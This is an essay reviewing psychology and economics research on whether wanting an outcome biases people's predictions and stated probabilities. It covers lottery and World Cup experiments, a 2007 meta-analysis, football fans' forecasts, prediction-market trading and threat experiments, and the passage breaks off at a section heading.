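Bar-Hillel and Budescu had doubts about the Dow Jones result. Comments from participants suggested that the $20 prize had suppressed a desirability effect. A participant's answer could not affect the index, so it could not help her win a lottery ticket, but it could win her $20 if it matched an expert's. She could try to do this by asking herself what an expert would say and ignoring her own hopes. Her answer would then reveal little about what she expected.

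The table makes the worry look more serious, because all five experiments with an accuracy payment found no effect or a reversed one, and the only positive result came from an experiment without a payment. But the lottery-ticket stories differed from the other tasks in many ways, and participants' comments are weak evidence of what influenced them. To find out whether the payment mattered, an experimenter would have to vary it while keeping the task the same.

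In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2013) showed students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price. He randomly assigned them to be "Farmers", who earned more if the price was high, or "Bakers", who earned more if it was low. Both groups also earned a bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to hedge by predicting the price that would earn them less. Farmers nevertheless predicted significantly higher prices than Bakers, and the difference was no smaller in sessions with a larger bonus.

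Mayraz found that the more confident students showed more bias, as did students who believed that financial prices are generally predictable. If students had thought the price was impossible to predict and simply written down the one they wanted, the least confident students should have shown the most bias.

Accuracy payments therefore don't always remove the influence of a stake. But Mayraz asked for prices, and wishes might shift a predicted price without shifting a stated probability, just as they often shift predicted winners but not stated probabilities. His experiment weakens the case that the $20 explains the Dow Jones result, but doesn't rule it out.

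### What comes to mind and how people judge it

Bar-Hillel and Budescu concluded that wishes, if they have any effect, influence which evidence comes to mind but not the probability people derive from a given body of evidence. For example, someone who hopes a firm will win a contract may remember more of its past successes, but would judge a fixed list of successes and failures as anyone else would.

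This explanation fits the grids and jars well, since participants could see all the relevant evidence. It fits the other experiments less well. Everyone who read a given story had the same text, yet the lottery ticket slightly affected their estimates. For the Dow Jones question, participants had to rely on their own knowledge of the stock market, so their wishes should have had the most influence there, but Bar-Hillel and Budescu found none. Readers may have imagined details missing from the stories, and the $20 may have suppressed the bias on the Dow Jones question. But because the explanation needs both of these assumptions to fit the results, the seven experiments don't test it rigorously.

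Cohen and Wallsten's experiment, published in 1992, is harder to reconcile with Bar-Hillel and Budescu's conclusion. As Krizan and Windschitl describe it, participants interpreted another person's statement, such as "likely", about whether a red-and-white spinner would land on white. Most of them interpreted the same words more optimistically when white would win them money than when it would lose them money. Bar-Hillel and Budescu could answer that a vague word, unlike a jar of beads, is not fixed evidence. But that answer considerably limits their conclusion, because the evidence for most real forecasts is more like a vague word than a jar of beads.

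### Payments and labels in the World Cup

In *Predicting World Cup results*, Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2007) looked again for desirability bias, using the 2002 and 2006 football tournaments, a setting notorious for wishful thinking. Babad had questioned more than 1,000 football fans before matches in the 1980s, and 93% predicted that their own team would win. Such figures show only a correlation between wanting a result and predicting it, so Bar-Hillel and colleagues ran experiments in which they made participants want particular outcomes.

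Bar-Hillel and colleagues asked participants to estimate the probability that various teams would win their next World Cup matches. The researchers promised each participant money if one randomly chosen team won its match. Participants gave that team a higher probability of winning than did participants who would be paid if its opponent won. Because the choice of team was random, this looked like the effect that the earlier experiments had failed to produce.

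In a follow-up study, Bar-Hillel and colleagues removed the money and told participants only that one team was "of special interest". Participants still gave that team a higher probability than did those who saw the label on its opponent. The shift was very similar in size to the one the payment had produced.

Bar-Hillel and colleagues attribute both shifts to salience, meaning that one team stands out and gets more attention. A participant who has that team in mind may think of reasons it could win and give less thought to its opponent's strengths. A promise of money singles out a team just as a label does. If singling out a team is enough to produce the whole shift, there is no need to assume that desire added anything. The researchers present this conclusion only as a possibility.

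The salience explanation also applies to the small positive result from 1995. Like the World Cup payments, the lottery ticket drew some readers' attention to one contestant and other readers' attention to the rival. In the grid and jar experiments, the gain and the loss were attached to the same colour, so both drew attention to that colour and any effect of attention should have cancelled out. Attention should also have had little effect on the Dow Jones estimates, because both groups' tickets depended on whether the same large change occurred. The two positive results come from the designs in which the stake singled out different contestants for different people. This is arguably better evidence for salience than the similar size of the two World Cup shifts, but it is not conclusive, because the presence or absence of accuracy payments would explain the 1995 results equally well.

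Salience cannot explain the bias in predictions. In the card experiment by Windschitl and colleagues, attention alone should have made students predict a card more often when it could cost them a dollar, but they predicted it less often. Singling out a competitor also does not always raise its judged chances. In the basketball study by Park and colleagues, the promise of a candy bar gave students an obvious reason to focus on one team, but it barely changed which team they called more likely to win. Likelihood judgments did shift in the race study, but attention to the assigned runner could explain some or all of that shift.

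### Do similar shifts have the same cause?

The payment and the label can have effects of similar size even if the payment works partly through desire. Suppose, hypothetically, that each raises a team's stated probability by eight percentage points. If both draw the same amount of attention, desire has added nothing. But the label "of special interest" is an explicit cue to notice a team, so it may draw more attention than a small payment does. Attention might then account for only four of the payment's eight points, and desire for the other four.

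Unlike the payment, the label may also have led participants to infer that a team was strong or likely to cause an upset, since the researchers found it especially interesting. Part of the label's effect would then come from this inference, and the effect of attention alone would be smaller than the follow-up study suggests.

Statistical error adds to the uncertainty. If a study measures each of two shifts with a standard error of three points, the standard error of their difference is about 4.2 points (three times the square root of two). Two measured shifts of eight points would then be compatible with a true difference of up to about eight points in either direction, so a contribution from desire as large as the whole observed shift could go undetected.

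Krizan and Windschitl suggested separating the effects of desire and attention by varying how much people want an outcome. A promise of $50 and a promise of $5 both single out a team, so a larger shift for $50 would point towards desire, although the larger sum might also attract more attention. A more decisive test would make some participants lose money if the target team won. Attention should still raise their estimates of that team's chances, while desire should lower them. The arousal explanation in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* (Vosgerau, 2010) also implies that estimates rise whether people stand to gain or lose.

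Even if such a test gives a clear result, attention and desire may not be competing explanations. Krizan and Windschitl (2009) suggest that a wish may lead people to dwell on the evidence about the outcome they want, or to imagine that outcome repeatedly. Desire would then cause the bias by directing attention. Bar-Hillel and Budescu had reached a similar conclusion in 1995, when they proposed that wishes influence which evidence comes to mind. The label shows that attention can shift estimates without a wish, but a wish may still be one cause of where attention goes.

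The size of the bias may matter more than its source to someone who has to use a forecast. People pay more attention to outcomes they have a stake in. An investor with most of her savings in one company will think about that company more than about its competitors. If this raises her estimate of its success, the estimate is too high whether or not hope contributed. The World Cup result is therefore a reason to distrust estimates from people with a stake, even if Bar-Hillel and colleagues are right about its cause.

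The cause does matter for correcting the estimate. Suppose the investor has lent the company money and will lose it if the company goes bankrupt. Desire would lead her to underestimate the chance of bankruptcy, but attention may lead her to overestimate it, because she worries about it constantly. Replacing her with someone who has no money at stake would remove the influence of desire, but might not remove the influence of attention. An analyst who has spent a year studying whether the company will go bankrupt has no stake in the answer, but may overestimate the chance for the same reason.

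## The 2007 meta-analysis of desirability experiments

Krizan and Windschitl combined half a century of experiments with conflicting results in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, the first broad review of the subject. They searched conference proceedings and databases of psychology papers and dissertations, and asked researchers on two mailing lists for unpublished work. They included studies in which the experimenter varied how desirable an outcome was and participants had no real control over the outcome but had to predict it, judge its likelihood or bet on it. Seventeen reports qualified, two of them unpublished. In 2009, they put the total at 30 studies, which they thought surprisingly few for such a popular idea.

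A meta-analysis averages the results of separate studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Krizan and Windschitl analyzed games of chance separately from more realistic events, such as contests between people, and predictions separately from likelihood judgments. They didn't pool the four betting studies because two of them reported too little information to calculate an effect.

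| Answer and kind of event | Samples | Participants | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, games of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 | 1.89 to 2.71 |
| Likelihood judgments, games of chance | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Likelihood judgments, more realistic events | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 | 0.08 to 0.31 |

If 60% of people predicted an outcome when they wanted it and 40% predicted it when they didn't, the odds ratio would be about 2.26. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a g of 0.20 is a difference of four points between people who want the outcome and people who want the opposite, with an interval of about 1.6 to 6.2 points. Wanting the outcome adds only two points if someone with no stake would answer halfway between the two groups.

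To compare predictions with likelihood judgments, Krizan and Windschitl converted the results for games of chance to a common scale. The odds ratio was 2.26 for predictions and 1.01 for likelihood judgments, a highly significant difference. They could not do the same for realistic events because nobody had yet published an experiment that varied what people wanted and asked them to predict the outcome of such an event; the basketball and obstacle-race experiments came later.

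The result for predictions is the most secure of the three. The twelve samples differed by little more than would be expected by chance. Krizan and Windschitl left out Marks's experiment with children, which found an unusually large effect that would have raised the average, and a 1964 study by Scheibe, which found no significant effect and didn't report the figures they needed. The odds ratio was 2.09 in studies that paid participants for accuracy or told them to be accurate, and 2.31 in the others. This difference was not significant, but there were too few studies to rule out a real one.

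The odds ratio was 4.26 when half the cards in a deck were marked, which corresponds to about 67% against 33%. It was 2.55 when a tenth of the cards were marked and 3.89 when nine-tenths were. A given odds ratio corresponds to a smaller percentage-point difference near the end of the scale, where 3.89 can come from a shift as small as 83% to 95%.

### Darts, dots and trivia

The pooled figure of 0.20 for realistic events comes from five experiments. One is Bar-Hillel and Budescu's lottery-ticket study. Price ran two others, published in 2000, in which students on two arbitrarily formed teams competed at darts. Each participant threw one dart while the others watched. Price then picked one contestant from each team at random, and the remaining participants estimated each contestant's chance of landing closer to the bull's-eye. The two chances had to add up to 100%. Over eight pairs, participants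 rated their own team's contestants 3 to 10 percentage points more likely to win than the other team's members did.

The effect was no smaller among students who believed their team had not influenced their answers, which is a reason not to rely on people's assurances that they have set their loyalties aside.

The first dart experiment has the largest effect in the set, with a g of 1.30. Since no difference exceeded ten points, the standard deviation in that experiment can't have been more than about eight. Converting the pooled g of 0.20 to "four points" assumes a standard deviation of 20, so the conversion is only an illustration.

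Price made people want an outcome only indirectly, by putting them on a team. People may also think a teammate is more skilful, whether or not they care who wins. Price's second experiment suggested that desire, not some other aspect of being on a team, was responsible for the effect.

In Klein's 1999 experiment, participants could win $15 if a particular competitor beat another at estimating numbers of dots over ten trials. Some participants judged the competitors' chances immediately, while others first learned that the person they were judging had won the first trial. The prize raised estimates only in the second group. Winning the first of ten trials is weak evidence, but it seems to have given people an excuse to believe what they hoped, which fits Kunda's argument about the need for a justification.

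Klein's design has a flaw. Participants learned that they had already beaten the competitor they were hoping for, which may have changed how good they thought that person was. Krizan and Windschitl noticed this problem but found it hard to see why it would matter only for people who knew the result of the first trial.

The fifth experiment, a trivia contest described in *Team allegiance can lead to both optimistic and pessimistic predictions* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007), is the most informative about how a wish might affect a probability. In it, 88 students arrived in groups of four and rated abstract paintings. The researchers then split each group into two pairs, supposedly by artistic taste but really at random. Each student's teammate was to compete against a member of the other pair, and the student could earn up to $8 depending on how the team did. Before the contest, half the students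 estimated their teammate's chances of winning each of 20 categories, and the other half estimated the opponent's. Ten categories were easy, such as pop culture, and ten were hard, such as the history of Mesopotamia.

On easy topics, the students gave their teammate a 65% chance on average and the opponent a 54% chance. On hard topics, they gave their teammate 33% and the opponent 40%. The students wanted their teammate to win, but their estimates for the teammate and the opponent did not differ significantly overall.

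These answers also can't all be right, because every category had one winner and the two competitors' chances should add up to 100%. The averages add up to 119% for the easy topics and 74% for the hard ones. Students seem to have considered whether the person in the question knew the topic and neglected whether the other person knew it too, which psychologists call focalism. Krizan and Windschitl argue that wanting someone to win has a similar effect, because it draws attention to that person's strengths and weaknesses.

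The students' ratings of each competitor's knowledge support this explanation. On average, students rated their teammate and the opponent as about equally knowledgeable, so they had not persuaded themselves that their teammate knew more. But the teammate's rated knowledge predicted the chances they gave much more strongly than the opponent's did (average coefficients of .39 and .17). The students rated knowledge after estimating the chances, however, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match their estimates.

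The experiment also shows that researchers' choice of questions can determine what they find. Krizan and Windschitl would have reported an 11-point desirability bias if they had asked only about easy topics, and pessimism if they had asked only about hard ones.

### Averaging results that disagree

Krizan and Windschitl found seven experiments on realistic events but could calculate an effect for only five.

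| Experiment | What made the outcome desirable | g |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, appealing details | Imagined benefit | Not calculable (no significant effect) |
| Stories, lottery ticket | Ticket for a $75 lottery | 0.15 |
| Dow Jones index | Ticket for a $75 lottery | Not calculable (no significant effect) |
| Darts, first experiment | Team membership | 1.30 |
| Darts, second experiment | Team membership | 0.67 |
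| Dot estimation | $15 prize | 0.71 |
| Trivia teams | Team membership and up to $8 | −0.21 |

Of the five values, only the lottery-ticket result is especially close to 0.20. Krizan and Windschitl used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study measures the same underlying effect and that results differ only because of sampling error. That assumption is hard to defend here because a story about rival firms, a dart contest and a trivia game differ in the evidence people have, how much they care and what they have to estimate.

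The usual check, a statistic called Q, adds up how far the studies lie from the pooled average, counting precise studies more heavily. If five studies all measured the same effect, Q would be about 4 on average, one less than the number of studies, but here it was 19.31. A related statistic, I², estimates the share of the variation between results that sampling error can't explain. For five studies it equals (Q − 4)/Q, or about 79% here. I² is about 72% for likelihood judgments in games of chance, so the average of 0.01 there also combines results that point in opposite directions.

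When studies disagree this much, the pooled average depends heavily on how a researcher weights them. The simple average of the five values is 0.52, more than twice the pooled estimate. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, would weight the five more equally and give a wider interval. Weighting the five values equally gives a rough interval of about −0.2 to 1.2, which includes both no effect and a very large one. The reported interval of 0.08 to 0.31 is therefore much too narrow to predict the next experiment's result.

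Leaving out the two experiments without a calculable effect probably made the average too high. If both had found an effect of zero and had carried average weight, the pooled g would fall from 0.20 to about 0.14, which is less than three points when the standard deviation is 20. Krizan and Windschitl estimated that it would take 19 undiscovered null results to make the average non-significant. That estimate doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter, and it applies only if the missing studies found no effect rather than a reversed one.

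An apparent error in the trivia result works in the other direction. The meta-analysis lists its g as −0.21, but the published averages are slightly optimistic, with students giving their teammate 49% and the opponent 47% across easy and hard topics. Replacing the negative value with a small positive one would raise the pooled estimate.

The studies were also small. An experiment that compares two separate groups and asks each person once needs nearly 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. The five realistic experiments had 409 participants in total. Asking each person for many judgments, as Price did, makes an experiment more sensitive, but it can't make up for having so few different kinds of event. The five experiments show at most that wanting an outcome sometimes raises the probability people give it.

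### Known and unknown odds

The result for games of chance, an effect of 0.01 with an interval that excludes 0.20, is weaker evidence than it looks. In four of the nine samples, participants knew the composition of the deck they were drawing from, so they could copy the probability whatever they hoped for. Their answers are a poor guide to how they would judge the likely outcome of a court case or an election.

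Bar-Hillel and Budescu's experiments with grids and bead jars avoid that problem, but participants still had everything relevant in front of them. For most forecasts, people first have to decide what to look for and what to recall.

Krizan and Windschitl proposed nine ways in which a wish might change a likelihood judgment, five of which operate while people gather evidence. Suppose a woman will receive $1,000 if a certain company wins a contract. She may enjoy imagining the win and so think of more ways it could happen. She may also look for reasons why the company would win but not for reasons why its competitor would. She would have no opportunity to do either if the prize depended instead on drawing a marked card from a deck with a stated number of them.

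Some of the proposed mechanisms would make her more pessimistic. She may brace for disappointment, and she may also react more strongly to bad news about the company than someone with nothing at stake. So although a wish can influence an estimate more when the odds are unknown, it could push the estimate up or down.

Mayraz found evidence that uncertainty matters. In his experiment with price charts, the stake shifted students' forecasts less for charts that left them less uncertain about the future price. But the students forecast prices, not probabilities, and the null result for the Dow Jones index is evidence against an effect of uncertainty. Still, the near-zero result for card draws can't be assumed to hold for questions where no one can supply the odds.

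### Later estimates

No later meta-analysis appears to have replaced the 2007 estimates for stated probabilities. In 2022, Windschitl and colleagues pooled their own studies of predictions, which used toy-car races and a computer game, and found an average effect of d = 1.11 (interval 0.74 to 1.48). Cohen's d is nearly the same measure as Hedges' g. In the first car study, participants predicted a win for the yellow team in 75% of evenly matched races when it was their own team and in 43% when it was not.

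This effect size is not directly comparable with the odds ratio from card draws. Each participant predicted many races, so d measures the gap between the two groups relative to the variation in people's average answers, which is smaller than the variation in single predictions. But these studies add the predictions about more realistic events that were missing in 2007. In the same paper, Windschitl and colleagues still described the evidence on likelihood judgments as mixed.

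In 2009, Krizan and Windschitl called the direct evidence for wishful thinking "at best, mixed". *Not by desire alone*, a later paper, argues that newer demonstrations have eased the doubts raised by their 2007 meta-analysis. That is a fair description of the research on predictions, but it is harder to accept for stated probabilities, where some of the newer experiments again found little or no bias. In *Optimism Biases*, Windschitl and Stuart keep the desirability experiments separate from studies in which people compare their own prospects with other people's.

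Vosgerau explained mixed results by proposing that people mistake their excitement about a stake for a sign that the outcome is likely, but this explanation has since lost support. In 2016, de Molière and Harris reported that they could not replicate the earlier findings, and their meta-analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. However, that meta-analysis examined whether having any stake in an outcome raises probability estimates, not whether people give higher probabilities to outcomes they want than to outcomes they don't.

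The newest work, *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions* by Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), examines how the bias in predictions arises. They had 147 people predict the colour of a square chosen at random from a two-colour grid, after making some colours more desirable than others. They analysed the answers with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up until there is enough for one answer. Participants needed less evidence to predict a colour they wanted, much as Price and Marquez had suggested in 2005. Participants also more readily interpreted what they saw as evidence for that colour.

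The second finding is some evidence against Bar-Hillel and Budescu's view that wishes don't change how people judge the evidence in front of them. If a wish changes how people read a grid, it could also change the probability they would state. But Strueder and colleagues asked only for predictions, and people may look at the grid differently when they have to name a colour than when they have to estimate a percentage.

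## Sports fans and prediction-market traders under feedback and payment

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people little reason to prefer one outcome beyond a few dollars or a lottery ticket. Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011), in *Hope Over Experience*, doubted that null results from such small prizes apply to people who care a great deal about an outcome. They studied fans of the National Football League (NFL), the professional American football league, who already had strong preferences.

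In each week of the 17-week 2008 season, fans predicted the winner and the points margin of every Sunday and Monday game. Massey and colleagues analysed the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys, a cut-off they had set in advance. A fan could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in her predicted margins, and the most accurate fan each week won a $50 gift card. The researchers did not ask fans for probabilities.

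The fans predicted a win for their favourite team 69% of the time, although those teams won only half their games. They predicted wins for other teams about 50% of the time. The weekly figure for favourite teams never fell below 60%. The bias shrank a little early in the season but then grew again, and was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

Fans learned from the results as the season went on. They got better at telling which games their favourite team would win, but not at predicting the margins. Bias can survive this kind of learning, because a forecaster whose temperatures are always ten degrees too high may still be good at telling warm days from cold ones.

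Krizan and Windschitl had suggested that people restrain their wishful thinking when events will soon prove them right or wrong. These fans stayed optimistic for months, even though they saw each forecast tested within days.

### Separating desire from knowledge

Fans may favour good teams, and they know more about their own team than about others. Massey and colleagues therefore controlled for several factors when they estimated how much desire changed the chance that a fan would predict a win. These included the point spread (the margin by which professional bookmakers expect the stronger team to win), the actual result, the team's record, its market-estimated chance of reaching the championship game, how much the fan knew about the team and how much of its last game she had watched.

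| Measure of desire | Increase in the chance of predicting a win |
|---|---|
| Favourite team, no controls | 18.8 points |
| Favourite team, with controls | 16.4 points |
| Liking for any team, per standard deviation | 4.2 points |
| Wanting the favourite team to win that week, per standard deviation | 5.0 points |

The controls barely reduced the effect, so differences in team strength and familiarity explain little of it. The result for liking shows that the bias wasn't confined to favourite teams.

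The weekly ratings are useful because a fan's desire for a win can change during the season while her history with the team stays the same. But fans gave these ratings after making their predictions, so predicting a win may have led them to report wanting it more. The analysis also adjusted for differences between teams but not for lasting differences between fans. If the keenest fans are generally more optimistic people, that would explain part of the result.

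Massey and colleagues also compared close games with one-sided ones, because wishes should have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. The bias was largest in close games. Fans predicted a win for their favourite team about 70% of the time when the point spread implied a 50% chance, and about half the time when it implied a 30% chance.

Massey and colleagues describe this as a 50% chance becoming a 70% chance for fans, but their data don't establish that. A fan who predicts a win may think it only 51% likely. Suppose unbiased estimates for an even game would vary around 50% with a standard deviation of ten points, and each fan predicts the result she thinks more likely. Adding about five points to every estimate would then make 70% of fans predict a win. The bias in belief could be smaller still if desire also lowers the threshold for predicting a win, as Price and Marquez proposed.

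Forecasts of a whole season come closer to measuring probabilities, because the number of wins a fan should expect is the sum of her team's chances in each game. Love, Kopeć and Guest (2015, *Optimism Bias in Fans and Sports Reporters*) asked 1,116 American fans how many of 16 games their favourite team and their most disliked team would win. On average, the fans predicted 9.59 and 6.10 wins, or chances of about 60% and 38% per game. The researchers weighted all 32 teams equally, so an unbiased group would have averaged eight wins, or 50%. By this measure the bias towards a favourite team was ten percentage points, about half the bias in the weekly predictions, although these were different fans and they were not paid for accuracy.

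The forecasts for disliked teams also help separate the effect of desire from that of attention. Bar-Hillel and colleagues had suggested that a team seems more likely to win simply because it stands out. A hated rival also stands out, but fans expected it to do worse than average, which fits an effect of desire.

Some of the optimism may still come from following one team closely. Love and colleagues also examined forecasts by 32 ESPN reporters who each covered a single team. The reporters predicted 8.93 wins on average, significantly more than eight. They may have come to want their teams to win, or they may have known about their own team's improvements and overlooked its opponents'.

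### Fifty dollars for a correct prediction

The fans in the 2008 study could lose very little by predicting that their favourite team would win. Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is Optimism Real?*, raised the stakes by promising fans either $5 or $50 for correctly predicting the winner of a single game. Of 770 fans, 407 predicted a game involving their favourite team. The other 363 predicted a game between two teams that were neither their favourite nor their least favourite.

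A fan who thinks her team has a 40% chance of winning gives up, on average, a fifth of the prize by predicting a win. That is $1 for a $5 prize and $10 for a $50 prize, compared with five cents in the card experiments.

Fans predicted a win for their own team 81.0% of the time when the prize was $5 and 75.7% of the time when it was $50, which was not a significant difference. If they had all picked the bookmakers' favourite, the figure would have been about 55%. With roughly 200 fans in each group, the results are compatible with anything from a slight rise to a fall of about 13 percentage points, so the larger prize may have removed some of the optimism but clearly didn't remove most of it. Mayraz likewise found that a larger accuracy bonus did not reduce the bias in price forecasts.

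The odds of predicting a win for the stronger team were 4.5 times as high among its supporters as among neutral fans, and 4.9 times as high among neutral fans as among supporters of the weaker team. The odds ratio between the opposing groups of supporters was therefore about 22, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found for randomly assigned runners in their race study. Years of supporting a team thus seem to bias predictions no more than a trivial stake does. Trivial stakes often leave stated probabilities unchanged, so the large bias in fans' predictions is only weak evidence that their probabilities are just as biased.

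Simmons and Massey tried to find out whether fans believed their predictions. After each prediction, they asked for the probability that the chosen team would win. They classed a fan as a "true believer" if she gave her chosen team more than a 50% chance, would be more surprised if it lost than if it won, rated her motivation to be accurate at the maximum and said she genuinely believed her prediction. The 313 true believers were still optimistic, though somewhat less so than the whole sample.

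This result is relevant to stated probabilities as well as predictions. Supporters of weaker teams who met the criteria were more likely than neutral true believers to pick the weaker team, and all of them gave their pick more than a 50% chance. But they stated that chance just after making a prediction they could not change, so some may have chosen a number to match it. Simmons and Massey's averages don't show whether this happened, because they combine the probabilities fans gave to whichever team they picked, which was sometimes their own team's opponent.

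Babad and Katz (1991), in *Wishful Thinking—Against All Odds*, studied soccer fans at stadiums and betting stations in Israel. They found strong wishful thinking in every setting, and telling fans to be objective did not reduce it. Even when betting their own money, fans favoured their own teams against their financial interest. People who choose to bet have more reason to be accurate than people answering a questionnaire, so these bets are good evidence that the bias affects behaviour. They are weaker evidence that it affects belief, because the Israeli fans, like the college fans who refused a free bet against their team, may have been giving up money out of loyalty.

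### Election traders

In prediction markets, people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, and others read the price as the event's probability. These markets are a more demanding test, because traders can bet large sums and those who bet on their hopes lose money to those who don't. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, found that a small market at the University of Iowa forecast the 1988 presidential election better than opinion polls did, although the average trader was biased. They argued that a few unbiased traders had set the price. An accurate price therefore doesn't show that the traders are free of wishful thinking. Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999), in *Wishes, expectations and actions*, reviewed several election markets and found that traders invested more heavily in the party they preferred.

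Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, examined trades on the 2024 US elections at Kalshi, a regulated American exchange. They inferred traders' politics from how their home postal areas had voted. Among people who made a single trade, the share of money placed on Republican outcomes was 6.8 percentage points higher for inferred Republicans than for inferred Democrats. The gap was 4.5 points among those with 11 to 100 trades and practically zero among those with more than 100, who accounted for 93% of the money traded.

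Crane and Strumpf found a gap of zero among heavy traders when they weighted bets by dollars, but when they counted each of these traders equally, the gap was 5.6 points and highly significant. Most of the money came from people who bet on both sides of a contract, and their bets had no partisan lean. Heavy traders who bet mainly on one side still leaned towards their own party, so the zero is not good evidence that money and practice remove the bias. The data also don't show that trading makes anyone less biased, since unbiased people may trade more and biased people may lose money and stop.

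A market can spread the bias in some conditions. In *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets*, Seybert and Bloomfield (2009) had participants bet on card draws and state probabilities. Participants bet more on the cards they wanted, but their stated probabilities were accurate. Seybert and Bloomfield then showed these bets to new participants who did not know what was in the decks. The newcomers treated the bets as information and overestimated the chance of the desirable cards. Newcomers who instead saw the first group's stated probabilities did not overestimate it. Because the experimenters controlled what people wanted, this study is firmer evidence than the election trades that wishes can affect stated probabilities, in this case through other people's bets.

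### Markets on people's own goals

People on the website Manifold trade with play money, and many open markets about themselves, such as whether they will finish a thesis draft by Friday. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 of these markets, opened by 1,660 people. The final prices gave the named outcome an average probability of 49.4%, but it happened in 45.0% of the markets, a gap of 4.4 points. For markets on external events, such as elections and product launches, the gap was 0.9 points.

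The error was larger when the outcome was uncertain. Among personal markets with a final price between 20% and 80%, prices were 9.4 points too high, compared with 1.2 points for external events. Part of this gap comes from other differences between the two kinds of market. When Chen and colleagues compared markets of similar size and duration at the same price, the personal ones were 2.2 points more optimistic.

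People's confidence in themselves did not make the prices too high. Nearly all the markets opened at 50%, and prices were already too high after a day of trading, even where the person who had set the goal never traded. On the first day, other traders lowered the prices of external events by an average of 4.5 points, towards the rate at which such events occur. They lowered the prices of personal goals by only 0.8 points, although people achieved those goals 44% of the time.

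Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for why traders overestimate the person's chance of success. The motivated explanation is that traders come to share her hopes. The informational explanation is that traders know her plans but little about her habits or progress, and give those plans too much weight. Even a stranger who doesn't care whether she finishes her thesis could make this second mistake.

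Markets on outcomes the person would not want, such as relapsing or falling ill, give little help in choosing between the explanations. Chen and colleagues identified 294 of them by keywords and found that their prices were too high by only 0.5 points, with an interval from 3.4 points too high to 2.4 points too low. Sympathetic traders would have kept these prices down, but so would traders who merely knew that misfortunes are uncommon, because the markets opened near 50% and the misfortunes happened only 27% of the time. The difference from other personal markets was also no longer significant after Chen and colleagues corrected for the number of exploratory tests.

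The motivated explanation implies that the person's friends should be the most biased, while the informational one implies that people who know her should forecast better than strangers. Traders who had previously interacted with the person picked the winning side about as often as strangers did, which supports neither explanation. But having traded in someone's market before is a poor measure of friendship, and comments wishing the person luck were too rare to use instead.

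Much of the information that corrected the price came from the person herself, whose trades accounted for 38% of the movement towards the eventual outcome. The figure was 9% for people who had opened markets on external events. This fits the informational explanation, but it would also fit a bias from sympathy, because someone who knew the truth would have had to correct sympathetic traders too. Chen and colleagues conclude that separating the two explanations would take an experiment that gives traders the same information and varies how much they care about the person.

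### What is lost without random assignment

The researchers did not assign people their preferences in these studies of fans and real-world markets, so the results have the same weakness as correlations in election surveys. Massey and colleagues controlled for how much fans knew about a team, but not for which information they had. A fan who mostly follows local news about her team might overestimate its chances even if she stopped caring who won. People may also adopt a team because they think highly of it, or come to dislike one they think is bad.

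Simmons and Massey varied how much they paid fans for accurate predictions. This helps to show whether fans mean what they predict, but not whether desire caused the prediction, since a sincere prediction can come from one-sided information just as easily.

Desire is still the most plausible explanation for many of fans' predictions. One-sided information could make fans optimistic about their favourite team, but it explains less well why they also favour other teams they like and are pessimistic about famous rivals. The case for desire is weaker for probability estimates. The season forecasts suggest a bias of about ten points per game, but no one has measured how much of it would remain if fans of opposing teams had read the same news.

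## Threatened losses and ambiguous evidence in economic experiments

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) threatened people with electric shocks and losses of money to study stronger feelings while keeping experimental control. In the five experiments reported in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, 1,714 people identified patterns on a screen, one of which could lead to a shock or a loss. They recognised the threatening pattern less often than the harmless one.

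The first experiment tested 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory. On each of 216 trials, a striped patch appeared for 0.15 seconds and participants said whether it tilted left or right. They knew beforehand which tilt was dangerous. If the patch tilted that way, they had a one-in-three chance of a shock during the next eight seconds. Engelmann and colleagues call the shock mild, but they set it at a level each participant had rated 7 to 9 on a pain scale from 0 to 10.

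Participants' answers had no effect on the shock, and correct answers could earn money, so participants did best to report what they saw. They were right about 72.3% of the harmless patches and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Leaning towards "harmless" produces this gap, because it raises accuracy on harmless patches and lowers it on dangerous ones. The dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, so a habit of answering "left" couldn't explain the gap.

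Three online experiments replaced the shock with a one-in-three chance of losing money. The table shows the difference in accuracy between harmless and threatening patterns, adjusted for difficulty and the size of the payment for accuracy.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | Threat | Gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one striped patch | Losing 10p or £5 | 16.5 points |
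| 3 | 426 | Overall lean of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4.3 points |
| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were red or blue | Losing £1 | 8.5 points |

All four gaps were highly significant, but it is unclear why they differ so much in size. Perhaps the people most afraid of shocks stayed away from the first experiment because the invitation mentioned them.

Carelessness caused by fear is unlikely to explain the effect, because it should have made participants clearly less accurate than in trials without any threat. In the second experiment their accuracy was 2.7 points lower on average, and in the fourth it was almost the same, because participants did worse on threatening patterns but better on harmless ones. The effect also did not depend on participants believing that answering "harmless" would keep them safe. Of the online participants, 81% correctly said afterwards that their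 answers had not influenced their losses, and the average gap in this group was still 8.3 points.

In all four experiments, the gap was larger when the pattern was harder to identify. In the shock experiment, it was about 2.5 points for easy and medium tilts and about eight points for the hardest. This is stronger evidence that ambiguity matters than the comparison of close and one-sided football games, because the experimenters controlled how clear each pattern was. As in the toy-car races, though, a lower threshold for one answer could produce the same result.

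### Did the threat change stated probabilities?

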